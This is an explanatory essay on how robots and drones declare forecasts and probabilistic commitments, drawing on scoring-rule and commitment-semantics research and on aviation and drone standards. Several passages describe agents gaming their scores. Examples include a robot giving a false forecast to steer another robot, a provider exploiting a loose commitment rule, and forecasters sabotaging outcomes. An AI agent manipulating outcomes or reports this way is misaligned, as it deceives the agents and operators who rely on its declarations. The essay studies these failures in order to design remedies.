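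Sometimes no such probability exists. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to two robots at a junction. The rival robot races for the junction whenever ours declares more than a 50% chance of crossing. Our robot crosses 25% of the time if the rival races and 80% of the time if it doesn't, so any declaration above 50% is too high and any other declaration is too low. A fixed point always exists when *f* is continuous, but here the rival's response jumps at 50%.

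The robot may also care how others respond, apart from any effect on its score, as it did when its company wanted rivals to stay out of the junction. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes scores that make such a forecaster report its true beliefs anyway. If our robot saves three seconds whenever another gives way, the warehouse could deduct the value of those seconds from its reward. But the warehouse would need to know what each response is worth to the robot, and a competing company has good reason to hide this.

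### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit that is more likely to catch a forecaster whose report is further from the truth. In one of Chan's models, the real probability drifts towards the forecast, as in our 80% example. The best report under the quadratic score, as long as it lies between 0 and 1, is then

$$\hat p=p+\frac{\alpha(2p-1)}{qc+2-4\alpha}$$

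Here *p* is the honest report, α is the strength of the drift (0.25 in our example), *c* is the fine, and *q* reflects how easily the audit detects a misreport. Without a fine, the robot declares 95%. If *q* is 2, a fine of 2 lowers this to 83% and a fine of 7 lowers it to 81%. Chan's version of the score runs from −1 to 0, so a fine of 7 is seven times the difference between the best and worst possible scores.

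No finite fine brings the declaration down to exactly 80%. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper score unless the honest probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. In Chan's other model, confident forecasts push the real probability back towards 50%, and forecasters understate their confidence instead. A designer who doesn't know how others will respond therefore can't tell whether to correct for overstatement or understatement.

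Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens and keep the audit. The forecaster can then affect only its expected fine, which is lowest when it is honest. For our robot, an inspector could compare each declaration with the planner's log. Fixed pay also removes the robot's reason to ignore the traffic, but a robot with a poor model of itself would have no reason to improve that model, because better forecasts would no longer earn more.

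Chan also doubts that anyone knows how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. A fine affects the robot's behaviour only if its designers built the fine into the objective it maximises. If a competing company designed the robot, the warehouse would probably have to fine the company.

### Declarations that depend on what others do

A robot facing the racing rival could declare an 80% chance of crossing if nobody races it and a 25% chance if somebody does. Both figures stay correct whatever the rival decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that this approach works when the condition captures the whole effect of the forecast on the outcome. If a third robot responds to the message, the declaration has to cover its choices as well and could quickly become too long to use.

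Ordinary scores still reward manipulation here. Suppose the second robot can give way or go first, and chooses whichever our robot declares will give it the better chance of crossing on time. The true chances are 50% if the second robot gives way and 25% if it goes first. If our robot declares both honestly, the second robot gives way, and our robot's average Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If our robot instead declares only a 20% chance when the second robot gives way, the second robot goes first, and the Brier score improves to 0.19. Our robot has given up a clear junction to be more predictable. Its record will look perfectly calibrated, because the second robot never gives way and the false 20% is never tested.

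Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent mainly for the value of the result and adding a score too small to change its decision. In the route example, adapting to the traffic is worth 2.7 seconds per trip. The quadratic score has a range of two points, so it can't make the robot ignore the traffic if each point is worth less than 1.35 seconds. This approach requires the warehouse to measure task value. When two options are nearly equal, the score has to be tiny to avoid changing the choice, but a wrong choice then does little harm.

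In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) consider forecasters who can do damage to make their forecasts come true, such as employees who bet that a product will fail and then sabotage it. A warehouse robot that earns points for predicting a blocked aisle could similarly block the aisle itself. Shi and colleagues identify all the proper scores that never reward such harm, but find that with *n* forecasters the payments can be roughly *n* times as high in the worst case.

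Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the part of the score that depends on how predictable the outcome is. For the Brier score, this leaves the squared gap between the declared and real probabilities, so an honest 50/50 and an honest 95/5 both get a penalty of zero. The warehouse can't see the real probability, but it can estimate the penalty from repeated trips:

$$\hat D=(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

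Here the robot declares the same probability *f* on each of *n* trips under the same condition, and $\hat p$ is the share of those trips on which it conforms. If it declares 90% on 100 trips and conforms on 80, its penalty is about 0.008. The estimate is correct on average even with two trips, but it is then far too noisy to judge a robot by. This remedy suits a robot that uses the same junction every day. However, it no longer rewards informative forecasts, such as separate probabilities for light and heavy loads.

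### Forecasters that compete

Hudson's remedy is to give each of two or more forecasters its own proper score minus the average score of the others. If two forecasters both honestly forecast 50/50, they each score 0.5 and the difference is zero. If they steer the decision towards an option with odds of 95/5, they each score 0.905 on average and the difference is still zero. A forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

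For each option, the decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker then chooses its best option and receives honest forecasts about that option. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. In a toy experiment with eight options and eight outcomes, forecasting models trained with an ordinary score learned to steer decisions towards predictable options, and the value to the user stopped rising, whereas it kept rising with the zero-sum score. Training with the zero-sum score also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

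The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information. An opponent that knows nothing and always says 50/50 scores 0.5 on the quadratic score whatever the outcome, so subtracting its score leaves the reward for predictability unchanged.

Competition between forecasters works badly if one of them is the robot whose action they are forecasting. Suppose an observer gives a 90% chance that the robot will use the junction. The robot can declare that it is certain to go round, and then do so. It scores 1 and the observer scores −0.62, so the robot wins by 1.62 points. Competition would therefore reward the robot for surprising the observer, although declarations are meant to prevent surprises.

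The warehouse should therefore run the competition between two forecasting programs that both read the planner's log but do not steer the robot. In Hudson's experiment, the competitors were two versions of one model, so this may not require much extra engineering. The robot would then publish the forecast, and its planner would pursue only the task.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that when the planner is separate, even a single forecaster can reach a fixed point if it treats past outcomes as given and refits its forecast to them. In our 80% example, a forecaster that starts at 95% sees the robot cross 84% of the time, so it declares 84% next. It then moves to 81% and soon settles at 80%. But Hudson warns that selection can reintroduce a reward for influencing outcomes. If the warehouse keeps replacing the robots with the worst scores, it will end up with predictable robots even if no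 planner ever sees a score.

### Charging for time and space

The interval score already penalizes the robot for reserving the junction, by one point per second of declared window. If our robot drives more slowly and declares 14 to 16 seconds instead of 10 to 20, it saves eight points but may add three seconds to its trip. This is worthwhile when other robots are queuing and can use the eight seconds, but at night, when no other robots are near, slowing down has no benefit.

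The warehouse could instead set the charge to match the delay each reserved second causes others. In this example, slowing down would be worthwhile only if a reserved second delayed others by more than 3/8 of a second. The warehouse would have to scale the charge for misses by the same factor, because otherwise the best window would no longer have a 90% chance of containing the crossing. A similar charge could apply to the width of a tube, at a higher rate in narrow aisles.

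A charge for width doesn't stop the robot from wasting time to match its declaration. If it reaches the junction after eight seconds, it will wait until its window opens. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, address this problem for workers who predict how long a task will take and then control how fast they work. They look for scores that reward an accurate prediction but always fall as the actual time rises. One score of this kind, for times under 60 seconds, is

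$$S=-x+\frac{x\hat x}{60}-\frac{\hat x^2}{120}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the predicted time and *x* is the actual time. The worker does best by predicting the average time the task takes at full effort. If the robot predicts 15 seconds but could finish in 12, it scores −10.9 for finishing early and −13.1 for waiting until 15. With an ordinary squared-error score, it would wait. Bacon and colleagues' rules also remove any gain from collusion, in which a worker and a manager agree on a slow prediction that the worker can easily match.

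Under this score, an agent declares an average time rather than a window with a probability, and it always scores better by finishing sooner. That is reasonable when delivering a pallet to an empty loading dock. At the junction, however, the second robot may be relying on the ten seconds before the window opens, so our robot should wait until it opens.

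## What an agent owes others when its plan changes

The robot loses little by waiting for the window to open if its plan hasn't changed. But suppose that five seconds after sending its message, the robot no longer expects to cross between 10 and 20 seconds. Its obligation to the second robot depends partly on what changed.

The robot's declaration was false if it did not match what the robot planned or expected when it sent the message. The robot has broken the declaration if it committed to something and then acted outside that commitment. The declaration is out of date if it was true when sent but no longer describes what the robot expects to do.

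| What changed | Example | False? | Broken? | Out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world surprised the robot | A forklift drops a crate in the aisle | No | No, if the stated 10% allowed for such accidents | Yes |
| The robot learned something about its model or goals | It finds that the route beyond the junction is slow | No, if it gave its honest estimate | Only if it responds in a way that its commitment rules out | Yes, if it now expects to act differently |
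| A principal gave new orders | The dispatcher sends it to another dock | No, unless it already expected the order | Yes, if the commitment binds the operator and the 10% did not allow for new orders | Yes |
| An engineer replaced or retrained the agent | An update installs a new driving model | No, unless the robot knew the update was coming | Only if the commitment passes to the new model, which then ignores it | Yes, until the new model confirms it |

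The robot has to follow the dispatcher's order, but the second robot braked because of a message from the warehouse's system, and it loses the same time whoever changed the plan. So it makes sense to treat the commitment as the operator's, and a new order as the operator changing its mind. The stated probability also has to account for such orders. If dispatchers reroute one trip in five, a 90% declaration is miscalibrated however well the robot drives.

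Zhang, Durfee and colleagues, in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty* (2016), repeat Xuan and Lesser's reasons for doubting that an agent will fulfil a commitment. Its actions may fail, its wishes may change, or its beliefs about the situation may change, including its belief that anyone still relies on the commitment. If the second robot has already turned down another aisle, our robot no longer owes it anything.

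Otherwise, the robot should warn whoever still relies on the message. On Owens's account, it has this duty even if it only predicted what it would do and promised nothing.

### When a change is worth announcing

A robot that announced every small change would keep the others busy replanning, and they might then have to announce their new plans too. Durfee and Lesser (1988), in *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, studied this trade-off in a simulated network of programs that solved problems together using partial global plans, which describe what several of the programs are doing. When plans changed, the programs had to decide whether reworking the partial global plans was worth the time and effort. Working predictably from slightly outdated plans could take less of both.

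The same calculation applies to the earlier junction example, where the second robot could slow down and lose 2 seconds, or drive at full speed and lose 15 seconds if the first robot was late. It should slow down once the chance of lateness exceeds 2/15, or about 13%. If that chance rises from 10% to 12%, a revision would not change what the second robot does, so there is no point in sending one. If it rises to 20%, a revision saves the second robot 1 second on average.

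Suppose that every robot that receives a revision spends half a second replanning. Broadcasting the revision to five robots then takes 2.5 seconds of replanning in total and saves only one second. Sending it to just the second robot is worthwhile, because it takes only half a second. The robot's original rule is to send a revision when its estimate for the window drops below 80%, which is a little late for this receiver. A threshold of about 87% would be better.

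The envelope already covers many small changes. If the robot now expects to cross at second 17 instead of second 15, but still has about a 90% chance of crossing inside its window, it doesn't need to send an update. Aviation and road standards have their own update rules.

### Conventions for dropping a commitment

Jennings argued, first in *Commitments and conventions* (1993), that coordination rests on commitments, which are pledges to undertake a course of action, and conventions, which are agents' means of monitoring their commitments as circumstances change. A convention specifies when an agent may reconsider a commitment and what it must then do. For example, it can require an agent that will not keep a commitment to tell the agents that depend on it. Levesque and colleagues imagined a driver who, without such a rule, could drop his goal of leading another driver home and speed off.

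Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, describe the usual grounds on which Jennings and others let an agent abandon its part of a shared goal. The agent may do so if it believes that:

- its part has become impossible;
- the shared goal is no longer worth pursuing;
- another agent has abandoned its own part.

These grounds are reasonable, but they don't cover how an agent should act before one of them applies. For example, they don't settle whether the robot may take a shortcut that has a 2% chance of making the crossing impossible or, if it may not, what it should do when every route carries some risk. The second ground is too permissive, because an agent that may drop a commitment whenever its preferences change has hardly committed to anything. The third adds little, since the other agent must have had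 a reason of its own.

Attaching conditions to the commitment doesn't fully solve this. The agent making the commitment (the provider) usually can't list everything that might go wrong, and the receiver usually can't check whether each condition held. A condition can also be so broad that the provider commits to nothing, as in "I will cross unless something better comes up". A penalty for withdrawal discourages frivolous changes, but the receiver doesn't learn from it how likely a withdrawal is.

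A single probability can replace the list. A factory that promises a delivery can tell its customer the probability that everything it needs will go right, instead of estimating separately whether suppliers will be on time, workers will strike and shippers will deliver. Zhang and colleagues make this number binding, whereas in earlier systems it was only a prediction that the provider could update at any time.

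### What a probabilistic commitment requires

Under their definition, a commitment consists of a set of states Φ that the receiver wants, a time *T* and a probability ρ. The provider must follow a policy π for which

$$\Pr_{k\sim\mu_0}\left(S_T\in\Phi\mid S_0=s_0,\,k;\,\pi\right)\ge\rho$$

Here $s_0$ is the provider's starting state and $S_T$ is the state at time *T*. Each *k* is a possible world, meaning one way actions might turn out and be rewarded, and $\mu_0$ contains the probabilities the provider gave these worlds when it made the commitment. For our robot, *T* is 20 seconds, ρ is 0.9, and Φ contains every state in which the robot has crossed at second 10 or later.

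Usually many policies satisfy this condition. The provider may follow whichever suits it best, and by doing so it keeps its commitment whatever happens. If the robot follows a 90% policy and a crate falls in its way, it has not broken its commitment. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a surgeon whose patient expects sound decisions within the standards of care, even if the operation does not go as they both hoped.

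The probability ρ is a minimum. If a robot commits to crossing with at least 90% probability and crosses on 99% of its trips, it has kept its commitments, but a receiver that treats the 90% as a forecast will plan for too many failures to cross. Once the robot has chosen its policy, it can prevent this by declaring the policy's actual probability of crossing alongside the minimum.

A provider that learns something new may switch policies, but it can't just pick one that reaches Φ with probability ρ from its current state. Suppose the robot's only risk is a forklift that blocks the aisle on 10% of trips, and the robot learns after five seconds whether the aisle is clear. If the aisle is blocked, no policy will get the robot across in time. If the aisle is clear, a 90% chance of crossing is too low, because the robot would then cross on only 81% of all trips (0.9 × 0.9).

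The new policy therefore has to match what the old one would have achieved from the current state:

$$\rho_t=\Pr_{k\sim\mu_t}\left(S_T\in\Phi\mid S_t=s_t,\,k;\,\pi_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_t$ contains the provider's updated beliefs about which world it is in. In the forklift example, $\rho_t$ is 100% when the aisle is clear and 0% when it is blocked. These average to the promised 90%.

The 2016 version of the rule was looser, allowing any policy that agreed with the provider's past actions and would have met the commitment if followed from the start. Zhang and colleagues later found that a dishonest provider could exploit this in some cases. Suppose a robot has promised a 50% chance of crossing, and traffic sends it into the left or right aisle with equal probability. Whichever aisle it ends up in, it then adopts the policy of crossing only from the other one. Either policy would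 have met the 50% commitment if followed from the start, but the robot never crosses. Under the newer rule, it has to keep the chance of crossing that its earlier policy gave for the aisle it is in.

### Learning midway that the route is costly

*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) gives an example with two equally likely worlds. A robot can go to a switch and open a gate for a human, who gains 3 points if the gate opens. The switch always works. In one world the way is clear, while in the other a crowd means the robot incurs a penalty for being at the switch. After its first step the robot learns which world it is in, and it can still go to a safe place instead.

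| What the robot undertakes | Its score if there is no crowd | Its score if there is a crowd | Its average | Average gain for the human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate with certainty | 1.01 | –5.01 | –2.00 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Open it with 50% probability | 1.01 | –0.81 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Nothing | –0.79 | –0.81 | –0.80 | 0 | –0.80 |

The paper gives the first average as –3, but its scores for the two worlds average –2. The 50% commitment has the highest total with either average. Its total would still be the highest if the human, unsure whether to wait for the gate, gained only 1 point on average from the commitment.

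A robot that has promised certainty must keep going through the crowd, even though it would be 4.2 points better off turning away. The human gains only 3 points from this, so the two would do better together if the human released the robot from its promise. Durfee and Singh do not consider renegotiation, but a message format could easily include a request for release.

A robot that has promised 50% may turn away from the crowd, because its policy allowed for this from the start. If there is no crowd, $\rho_t$ is now 100% and the robot must open the gate. It can't use the earlier 50% to justify going elsewhere. The 50% is the chance that the robot will find the job not worth doing, not the chance of bad luck, so the promise already accounts for a possible change of mind.

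This protects the human only on average over the two worlds. If crowds are more common than the robot thinks, the gate will open less than half the time. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) proposes a stricter version, in which the stated probability must hold in every world the provider considers possible. The robot would also have to open the gate on at least half of its crowded trips. If it opened the gate on exactly half of those and on all the others, its average score would fall from 0.10 to –0.95, but the human would no longer have to trust the robot's estimate of how common crowds are.

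Learning how the world works raises a harder question than learning about a new penalty. A robot can ignore the penalty and carry on as planned, with the same chance of success. But suppose it discovers that the floor is slippery, which cuts its policy's chance of success to 60%, and that another route would give it 95%. Under the newer rule it owes only 60%, provided that its original beliefs allowed for slippery floors. Durfee and Singh suggested that a faithful agent might sometimes have to switch to a policy outside the original set, though they noted that there may be no policy that restores the original chance. They left the problem open.

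### Planning ahead for what the agent might learn

The robot at the gate could offer a useful 50% commitment because it planned for what it might learn. Commitment-constrained lookahead, which Zhang and colleagues developed in 2020, generalizes this approach. The provider lists the beliefs it could reach within its next *L* steps, where a belief combines its physical state with the probabilities it assigns to the possible worlds. It then searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the commitment. For the first *L* steps, the policy's actions can depend on everything the provider has learned. After that, they depend only on its physical state and on what it believed at step *L*.

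If *L* covers the whole task, the method finds the best policy that keeps the commitment, but the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with *L*. If *L* is zero, the plan does not depend on anything the provider will learn. A larger *L* is usually better, but not always. In a constructed example from the paper, looking two steps ahead instead of one cuts the provider's expected reward from 0.4 to zero, because its later actions can no longer depend on the route it took at the first step.

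An iterative version plans only a few steps ahead and replans as it goes, replacing ρ with $\rho_t$ each time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the provider's overall behaviour still meets the original commitment.

The first experiment tested whether binding probabilities help at all. In a small maze, wind made nine in ten of the receiver's moves towards its goal fail. The provider could stop the wind by walking to a door and closing it, but did not know at the start whether it would itself benefit from the walk.

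| Provider's approach | Chance that it closes the door | Provider's score | Receiver's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues its own reward and predicts the result | 33% | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| Commits to a probability of 70% | 70% | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| Puts closing the door before everything else | 100% | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |

The provider earned 0.55 points less by committing to 70% than by pursuing its own reward, while the receiver gained 3.46 points. Raising the commitment from 70% to 100% reduced the provider's reward by another 3.72 points and increased the receiver's by only 2.82.

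In another test, a simulated rover had to sample valuable rocks and leave the area by step 15 without fail. With four rocks, planning once with *L* = 4 took 113 seconds and earned 0.90 on average, and the computer ran out of memory at *L* = 5. Looking two steps ahead and replanning every two steps took 132 seconds and earned 1.31 out of a possible 1.5, approximately.

How often the provider needs to replan depends on how often it gets new information. In one task, an agent had to raise an alarm soon after a hidden change, and new evidence arrived at every step. When the agent looked four steps ahead, it earned 0.28 if it replanned every step and 0.09 if it replanned every four steps, the same as if it had never replanned.

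These are small simulations in which the provider's list of possible worlds always includes the true one, and the receiver in the maze trusts what it hears. They show that a provider can adapt a good deal without breaking its commitment, but not how often real robots with imperfect models would deliver what they promise.

The freedom to adapt also affects how much a provider should promise. In a gate experiment that Durfee and Singh report, an early iterative method gave its best joint result with a promise of about 75%, while the other two methods did best at about 90%. The weaker promise left the robot more policies to choose from as it learned.

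### Promising that something will stay true

Our robot might promise to be clear of the junction by second 20, or to stay out of it until second 20. The first is an achievement commitment, a promise to bring about a condition that the receiver wants. The second is a maintenance commitment, a promise to keep such a condition true. The mathematics is nearly identical for the provider, but Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) showed in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* that a maintenance commitment is much harder for the receiver to plan around.

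The difficulty comes from what the commitment leaves out. It gives a probability for one moment, so that the provider can adapt in between, and the receiver has to guess the rest. With an achievement commitment, there is a safe guess, which is that the condition will not hold until the deadline. If the junction clears earlier, the second robot may regret not having known, but its plan still works. For this guess, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, prove that

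$$\text{loss}\le v^*_{M^+}-v^*_{M^-}$$

The loss is how much worse the receiver does than if it had known how the chance would change over time. The best the receiver could do is $v^*_{M^+}$ if the condition always held and $v^*_{M^-}$ if it never held.

The worst moment for a gate to shut is just as the receiver reaches it, so assuming that the condition in a maintenance commitment will fail at once, if it fails at all, is less cautious than it seems. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this in a corridor with positions 0 to 9 and a gate between 0 and 1. The receiver starts at position 3 and loses a point for every step until it reaches either end. It needs three steps if the gate is open and six if it has to go the other way, so assuming that the gate shuts at once would give a bound of 3 on its loss.

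Suppose the provider promises only a tiny chance that the gate will still be open at step 4. The receiver expects the gate to shut at once, so its first step is away from the gate. Then it sees that the gate is still open. It guesses that a gate that did not shut at once will stay open through step 4, so it turns back. It reaches position 1 at step 4, just as the gate shuts, and has to walk all the way to the other end. When the run stops after ten steps, it is still walking and has lost 10 points instead of 3, a difference of 7, which is more than twice the bound.

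Zhang and colleagues tried five strategies the receiver could use to fill in the missing probabilities, including two that search for the worst possible moment. For maintenance commitments, none keeps the loss within the bound in every case. They suspect that no strategy does, but have not proved it. Their proofs also assume that the condition changes at most once and that the receiver never prefers it to be false.

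Losses are smaller on average than in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues generated 2,500 random pairs of providers and receivers for each of several settings and measured the average loss as a percentage of the bound. For achievement commitments, the safe guess lost at most 0.4%. For maintenance commitments, guessing that the condition will last until the deadline lost up to 50%. Spreading the risk evenly over the steps lost up to 9.5%, but almost nothing when the commitment was the best one for the receiver.

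The 2020 paper on maintenance also tested a remedy in which the provider states probabilities for more points in time. With probabilities for the first step, the halfway point and the deadline, losses fell sharply for maintenance commitments and less for achievement ones. Our robot could declare a 99% chance of staying out of the junction until second 5, 95% until second 10 and 90% until second 20. Each extra figure rules out some of the policies the robot could otherwise switch to.

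### Whether good faith is enough for the receiver

The second robot needs a clear junction, and it lost 15 seconds by braking even if our robot acted in good faith. It also can't see what our robot believed when it made the promise, so our robot could claim after every broken promise that it had followed a 90% policy and been unlucky. Zhang and colleagues designed their rules for cooperative agents, and they say that verifying good faith remains an open question when others can see the outcomes but not the decisions.

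No robot can guarantee an outcome. Judging every commitment by its outcome would be simpler, but if the warehouse treated each miss as a breach, its robots would have good reason to promise less or declare wider windows. Good faith also affects outcomes, because a provider that keeps to the rules and has accurate beliefs will succeed at least as often as it promised. A receiver can test whether it did from the record, without seeing the provider's beliefs, but the test needs many declarations.

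An inspector can check a single case from the planner's log if the robot records its possible worlds, their probabilities and its policy when it makes the commitment. The inspector could later simulate the policy in those worlds to see whether it met the 90%, and check each change of policy against $\rho_t$. Watching the robot's movements is less reliable, because a robot that detours to collect a second pallet might seem to have given up on crossing when it could still get back in time.

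Neither the log nor the rules will reveal beliefs that are sincere but wrong. If the robot has never considered that the floor might be wet, it can satisfy the definition every time and still miss too often, and only the record will show this. Good faith also doesn't settle who should pay for a miss. Two companies could agree on compensation for every late crossing without treating lateness as evidence of dishonesty.

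### Replaced and retrained agents

An engineer might install a new driving model three seconds after our robot sends its message. The definition of a probabilistic commitment doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the same provider acts from promise to deadline and that its beliefs change only through what it observes. But the distinction between forecasts, intentions and promises suggests how to handle each kind of declaration.

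A forecast should expire when the model changes, because its 90% probability was based on the old model's simulations or record. The new model may drive differently even if the engineer meant to change something else. When Blandfort and Pawar trained language models only to predict their own behaviour, that behaviour shifted. Until the robot has made new trips to calibrate its windows, it should declare wider ones or leave out the probability.

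An intention has to be reissued when a robot's model is replaced, because the old model planned to cross and the new one may not. Until the new model makes that plan, the message has no intention to report. The new model should therefore start by reading the robot's outstanding declarations. It can adopt each one as its own plan and confirm it, or withdraw it and warn the receivers.

A commitment should survive a model update, because otherwise an operator could escape any promise by installing one. The commitment has to bind the operator, who must make sure that the new model inherits it. The old model could pass on $\rho_t$, its current chance of keeping the promise. The new model would then look for a policy that it estimates has at least the same chance. If it can't find one, it should say so at once, and the operator should be responsible for the breach, because the operator chose to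 replace the model.

Suppose the old model hands over a declaration with a 90% chance of success, but the new model, which predicts the wheels' behavior more accurately, estimates that no policy can do better than 70%. The new model should follow the 70% policy and send a revision with the new figure. Whether the operator has broken the original commitment depends on whether 90% was a reasonable estimate given the information the old model had, so the operator should keep the old model's log until every declaration covered by the log has expired.

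For short-lived declarations, the operator can avoid all this by waiting. If every message expires within 20 seconds, the robot can stop sending new ones, finish what it has declared and then install the update. Satellite operators, who publish predicted orbits a week or more ahead, can't pause for that long, so they would have to issue new predictions whenever a software change affects how a satellite will manoeuvre.

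Longer-lived declarations should also state the agent's version and settings, so that receivers know which calibration record to consult. The version label should apply only to the forecast and its calibration record. If it also limited the commitment, an operator could change the version to get out of the commitment whenever something better came up.

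## Declared flight volumes in aviation

Air traffic control has relied on declarations for decades. Before an airliner departs, its operator files a flight plan with a route, an altitude and estimated times. The plan includes little information about how far the aircraft might deviate from them. Once the aircraft is in the air, controllers mostly work from radar and instruct the crew.

### One shared path in space and time

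In trajectory-based operations, the crew, the airline and the controllers all plan from the same four-dimensional path, which covers three dimensions of space and one of time. The aircraft's flight computer predicts this path and sends it to the ground, and everyone uses that version until they agree on a new one.

The path has tolerances. On a route with a navigation requirement of RNP 1, an aircraft must stay within one nautical mile of the centreline for 95% of the flight time. Controllers can also set a required time of arrival at a particular point. Under the stricter of the usual standards, the flight computer should meet that time to within 10 seconds in 95% of cases.

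When controllers know arrival times early, aircraft can absorb delays with less extra flying. Suppose an aircraft is 200 nautical miles from an airport, flying at 400 knots, and the runway will not be free until two minutes after the aircraft is due. If the controller knows this immediately, the aircraft can slow to 375 knots and arrive when the runway is free. If the controller finds out when the aircraft is 20 nautical miles away, it has to fly a detour of about 13 nautical miles.

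No country runs all its airspace this way in 2026, but parts of the system are in daily use. In the United States, software assigns flights times to reach points on the way to busy airports, and controllers adjust speeds and routes to meet those times. In Europe, newer airliners can send their computed paths to the ground automatically, and rules from 2021 require control centres to be able to handle them by the end of 2027. Aircraft and ground systems still rarely negotiate a whole path from departure to arrival.

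The path an aircraft transmits is also less certain than it appears. A controller may change it a minute later, as the dispatcher did with the warehouse robot, and the flight computer can't predict the change.

### How a drone declares its flight

Controllers could not talk to thousands of small drones, so drone traffic management gives most of the work to software. Each operator uses a service supplier, which declares the operator's flights to other suppliers and checks them for conflicts. The main standard for this is ASTM F3548-21 (2021), which specifies how different suppliers' systems work together. ASTM, an international standards body, still listed this edition as active in April 2026.

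A drone's declaration, or "operational intent", is a set of four-dimensional volumes that touch or overlap. Each volume is a block of air with a start time, the earliest the drone could enter, and an end time, the latest it could leave. The supplier can size the block by adding up the errors in the planned path, in how well the drone follows it and in the drone's estimate of its position. It sets the times to allow for factors such as wind and a late departure.

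Suppose a drone will fly three kilometres at 10 metres per second, and may leave up to a minute late. The supplier could divide the route into ten blocks, each 300 metres long. The drone needs 30 seconds to cross a block, so allowing for the late start, each block has to stay reserved for 90 seconds. If the supplier instead declared one block for the whole route, it would have to reserve all three kilometres for six minutes. The single block takes up four times as much airspace, measured in metres of route multiplied by seconds.

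*A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, by Xue, Kuo and colleagues, quotes a rule from the standard that requires the drone to be inside its volumes for at least 95% of its total flight time. A drone on a 30-minute flight can therefore spend up to 90 seconds outside them. The 95% is a minimum, like the probability in a probabilistic commitment. It is the same for every flight, so a supplier can express greater uncertainty only by declaring larger volumes.

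Before take-off, the supplier looks up the other flights declared nearby. Two flights conflict if a volume from one shares at least one point in space with a volume from the other and the two volumes' time ranges overlap. A flight with lower priority has to plan around one with higher priority. Regulators decide whether to allow conflicts between flights of equal priority. If they don't allow them, the flight planned first keeps its volumes and the later one has to find another route or time. F3548-21 leaves the method to suppliers, and some flights will find no free route.

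The declaration then moves through a series of states:

| State | What has happened | What other suppliers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked the flight and found no forbidden conflicts | The planned volumes |
| Activated | The operator has started the operation | The same volumes |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes, or the operator tried to start too early or too late | The planned volumes plus "off-nominal" ones, which cover where the drone may go |
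| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan, or has been nonconforming for too long | Only off-nominal volumes |
| Ended | The operator no longer needs the airspace | Nothing, because the supplier deletes the declaration |

In the Nonconforming state, the supplier doesn't have to avoid conflicts when it draws the off-nominal volumes, because operators of nearby flights need to know where the drone may really go, even if that is through their own volumes. They can ask for its position and then decide whether to replan or avoid it. The flight returns to the Activated state if the drone gets back inside its original volumes, or inside new ones that have no conflicts, but a flight in the Contingent state can only end.

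ASTM points out that off-nominal volumes do not strictly represent intent, since operators don't mean their drones to stray. In the warehouse robot's terms, the supplier stops reporting an intention and issues a forecast instead. This is a sensible revision rule because receivers can tell from the state whether they have an intention or a forecast. When an operator has lost control of a drone, the forecast may have to cover everywhere the drone could reach on its remaining battery.

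A separate service monitors each operator's aggregate conformance over many flights and notifies the operator if it is too low. The operator may have built the volumes wrongly or misjudged how well the drone flies. This resembles the simplest calibration test, except that it checks only for volumes that are too small.

### Conflicts in a field test

*Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) reports on NASA's tests of an earlier version of this system in Nevada and Texas, with a mix of real and simulated drones. Of 327 ordinary flights, 16, all simulated, had unresolved conflicts with one another. In seven of the eight conflicting pairs, the same supplier managed both flights. Rios and colleagues suspect that some suppliers checked their flights against other suppliers' flights but forgot to check them against their own.

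Many more flights (208 pairs) overlapped because their operators had agreed to share airspace and keep their drones apart in some other way. Sharing saves space, but some suppliers took shortcuts when negotiating, such as accepting every request from a simulated aircraft.

Priority flights announced at short notice also caused conflicts. The volumes of 21 such flights overlapped those of 64 ordinary flights, 15 of which were still in conflict when the priority flights began. In one case, a real drone took off with a plan that conflicted with a simulated drone's, probably after the other supplier had refused to share the airspace. The real drone then left its declared volumes to fly to a mock emergency, without updating its plan. The simulated drone had to clear the emergency area. Because the real drone's operator had not revised its declaration, the simulated drone could land only by breaking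 the rules and descending through the real drone's declared volumes.

### The law in December 2026

The United States still has no general rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed one, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The proposal would require operators to use services that resolve conflicts before take-off and monitor conformance. The White House's regulatory office has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026. On 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still under way.

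Declared volumes under F3548-21 protect a drone only from other participating drones. For manned aircraft, the proposed Part 108 relies partly on right-of-way rules. In some circumstances, a manned aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone, with exceptions around airports and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on this in January 2026. Ryan notes that a later government audit found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between manned and unmanned aircraft.

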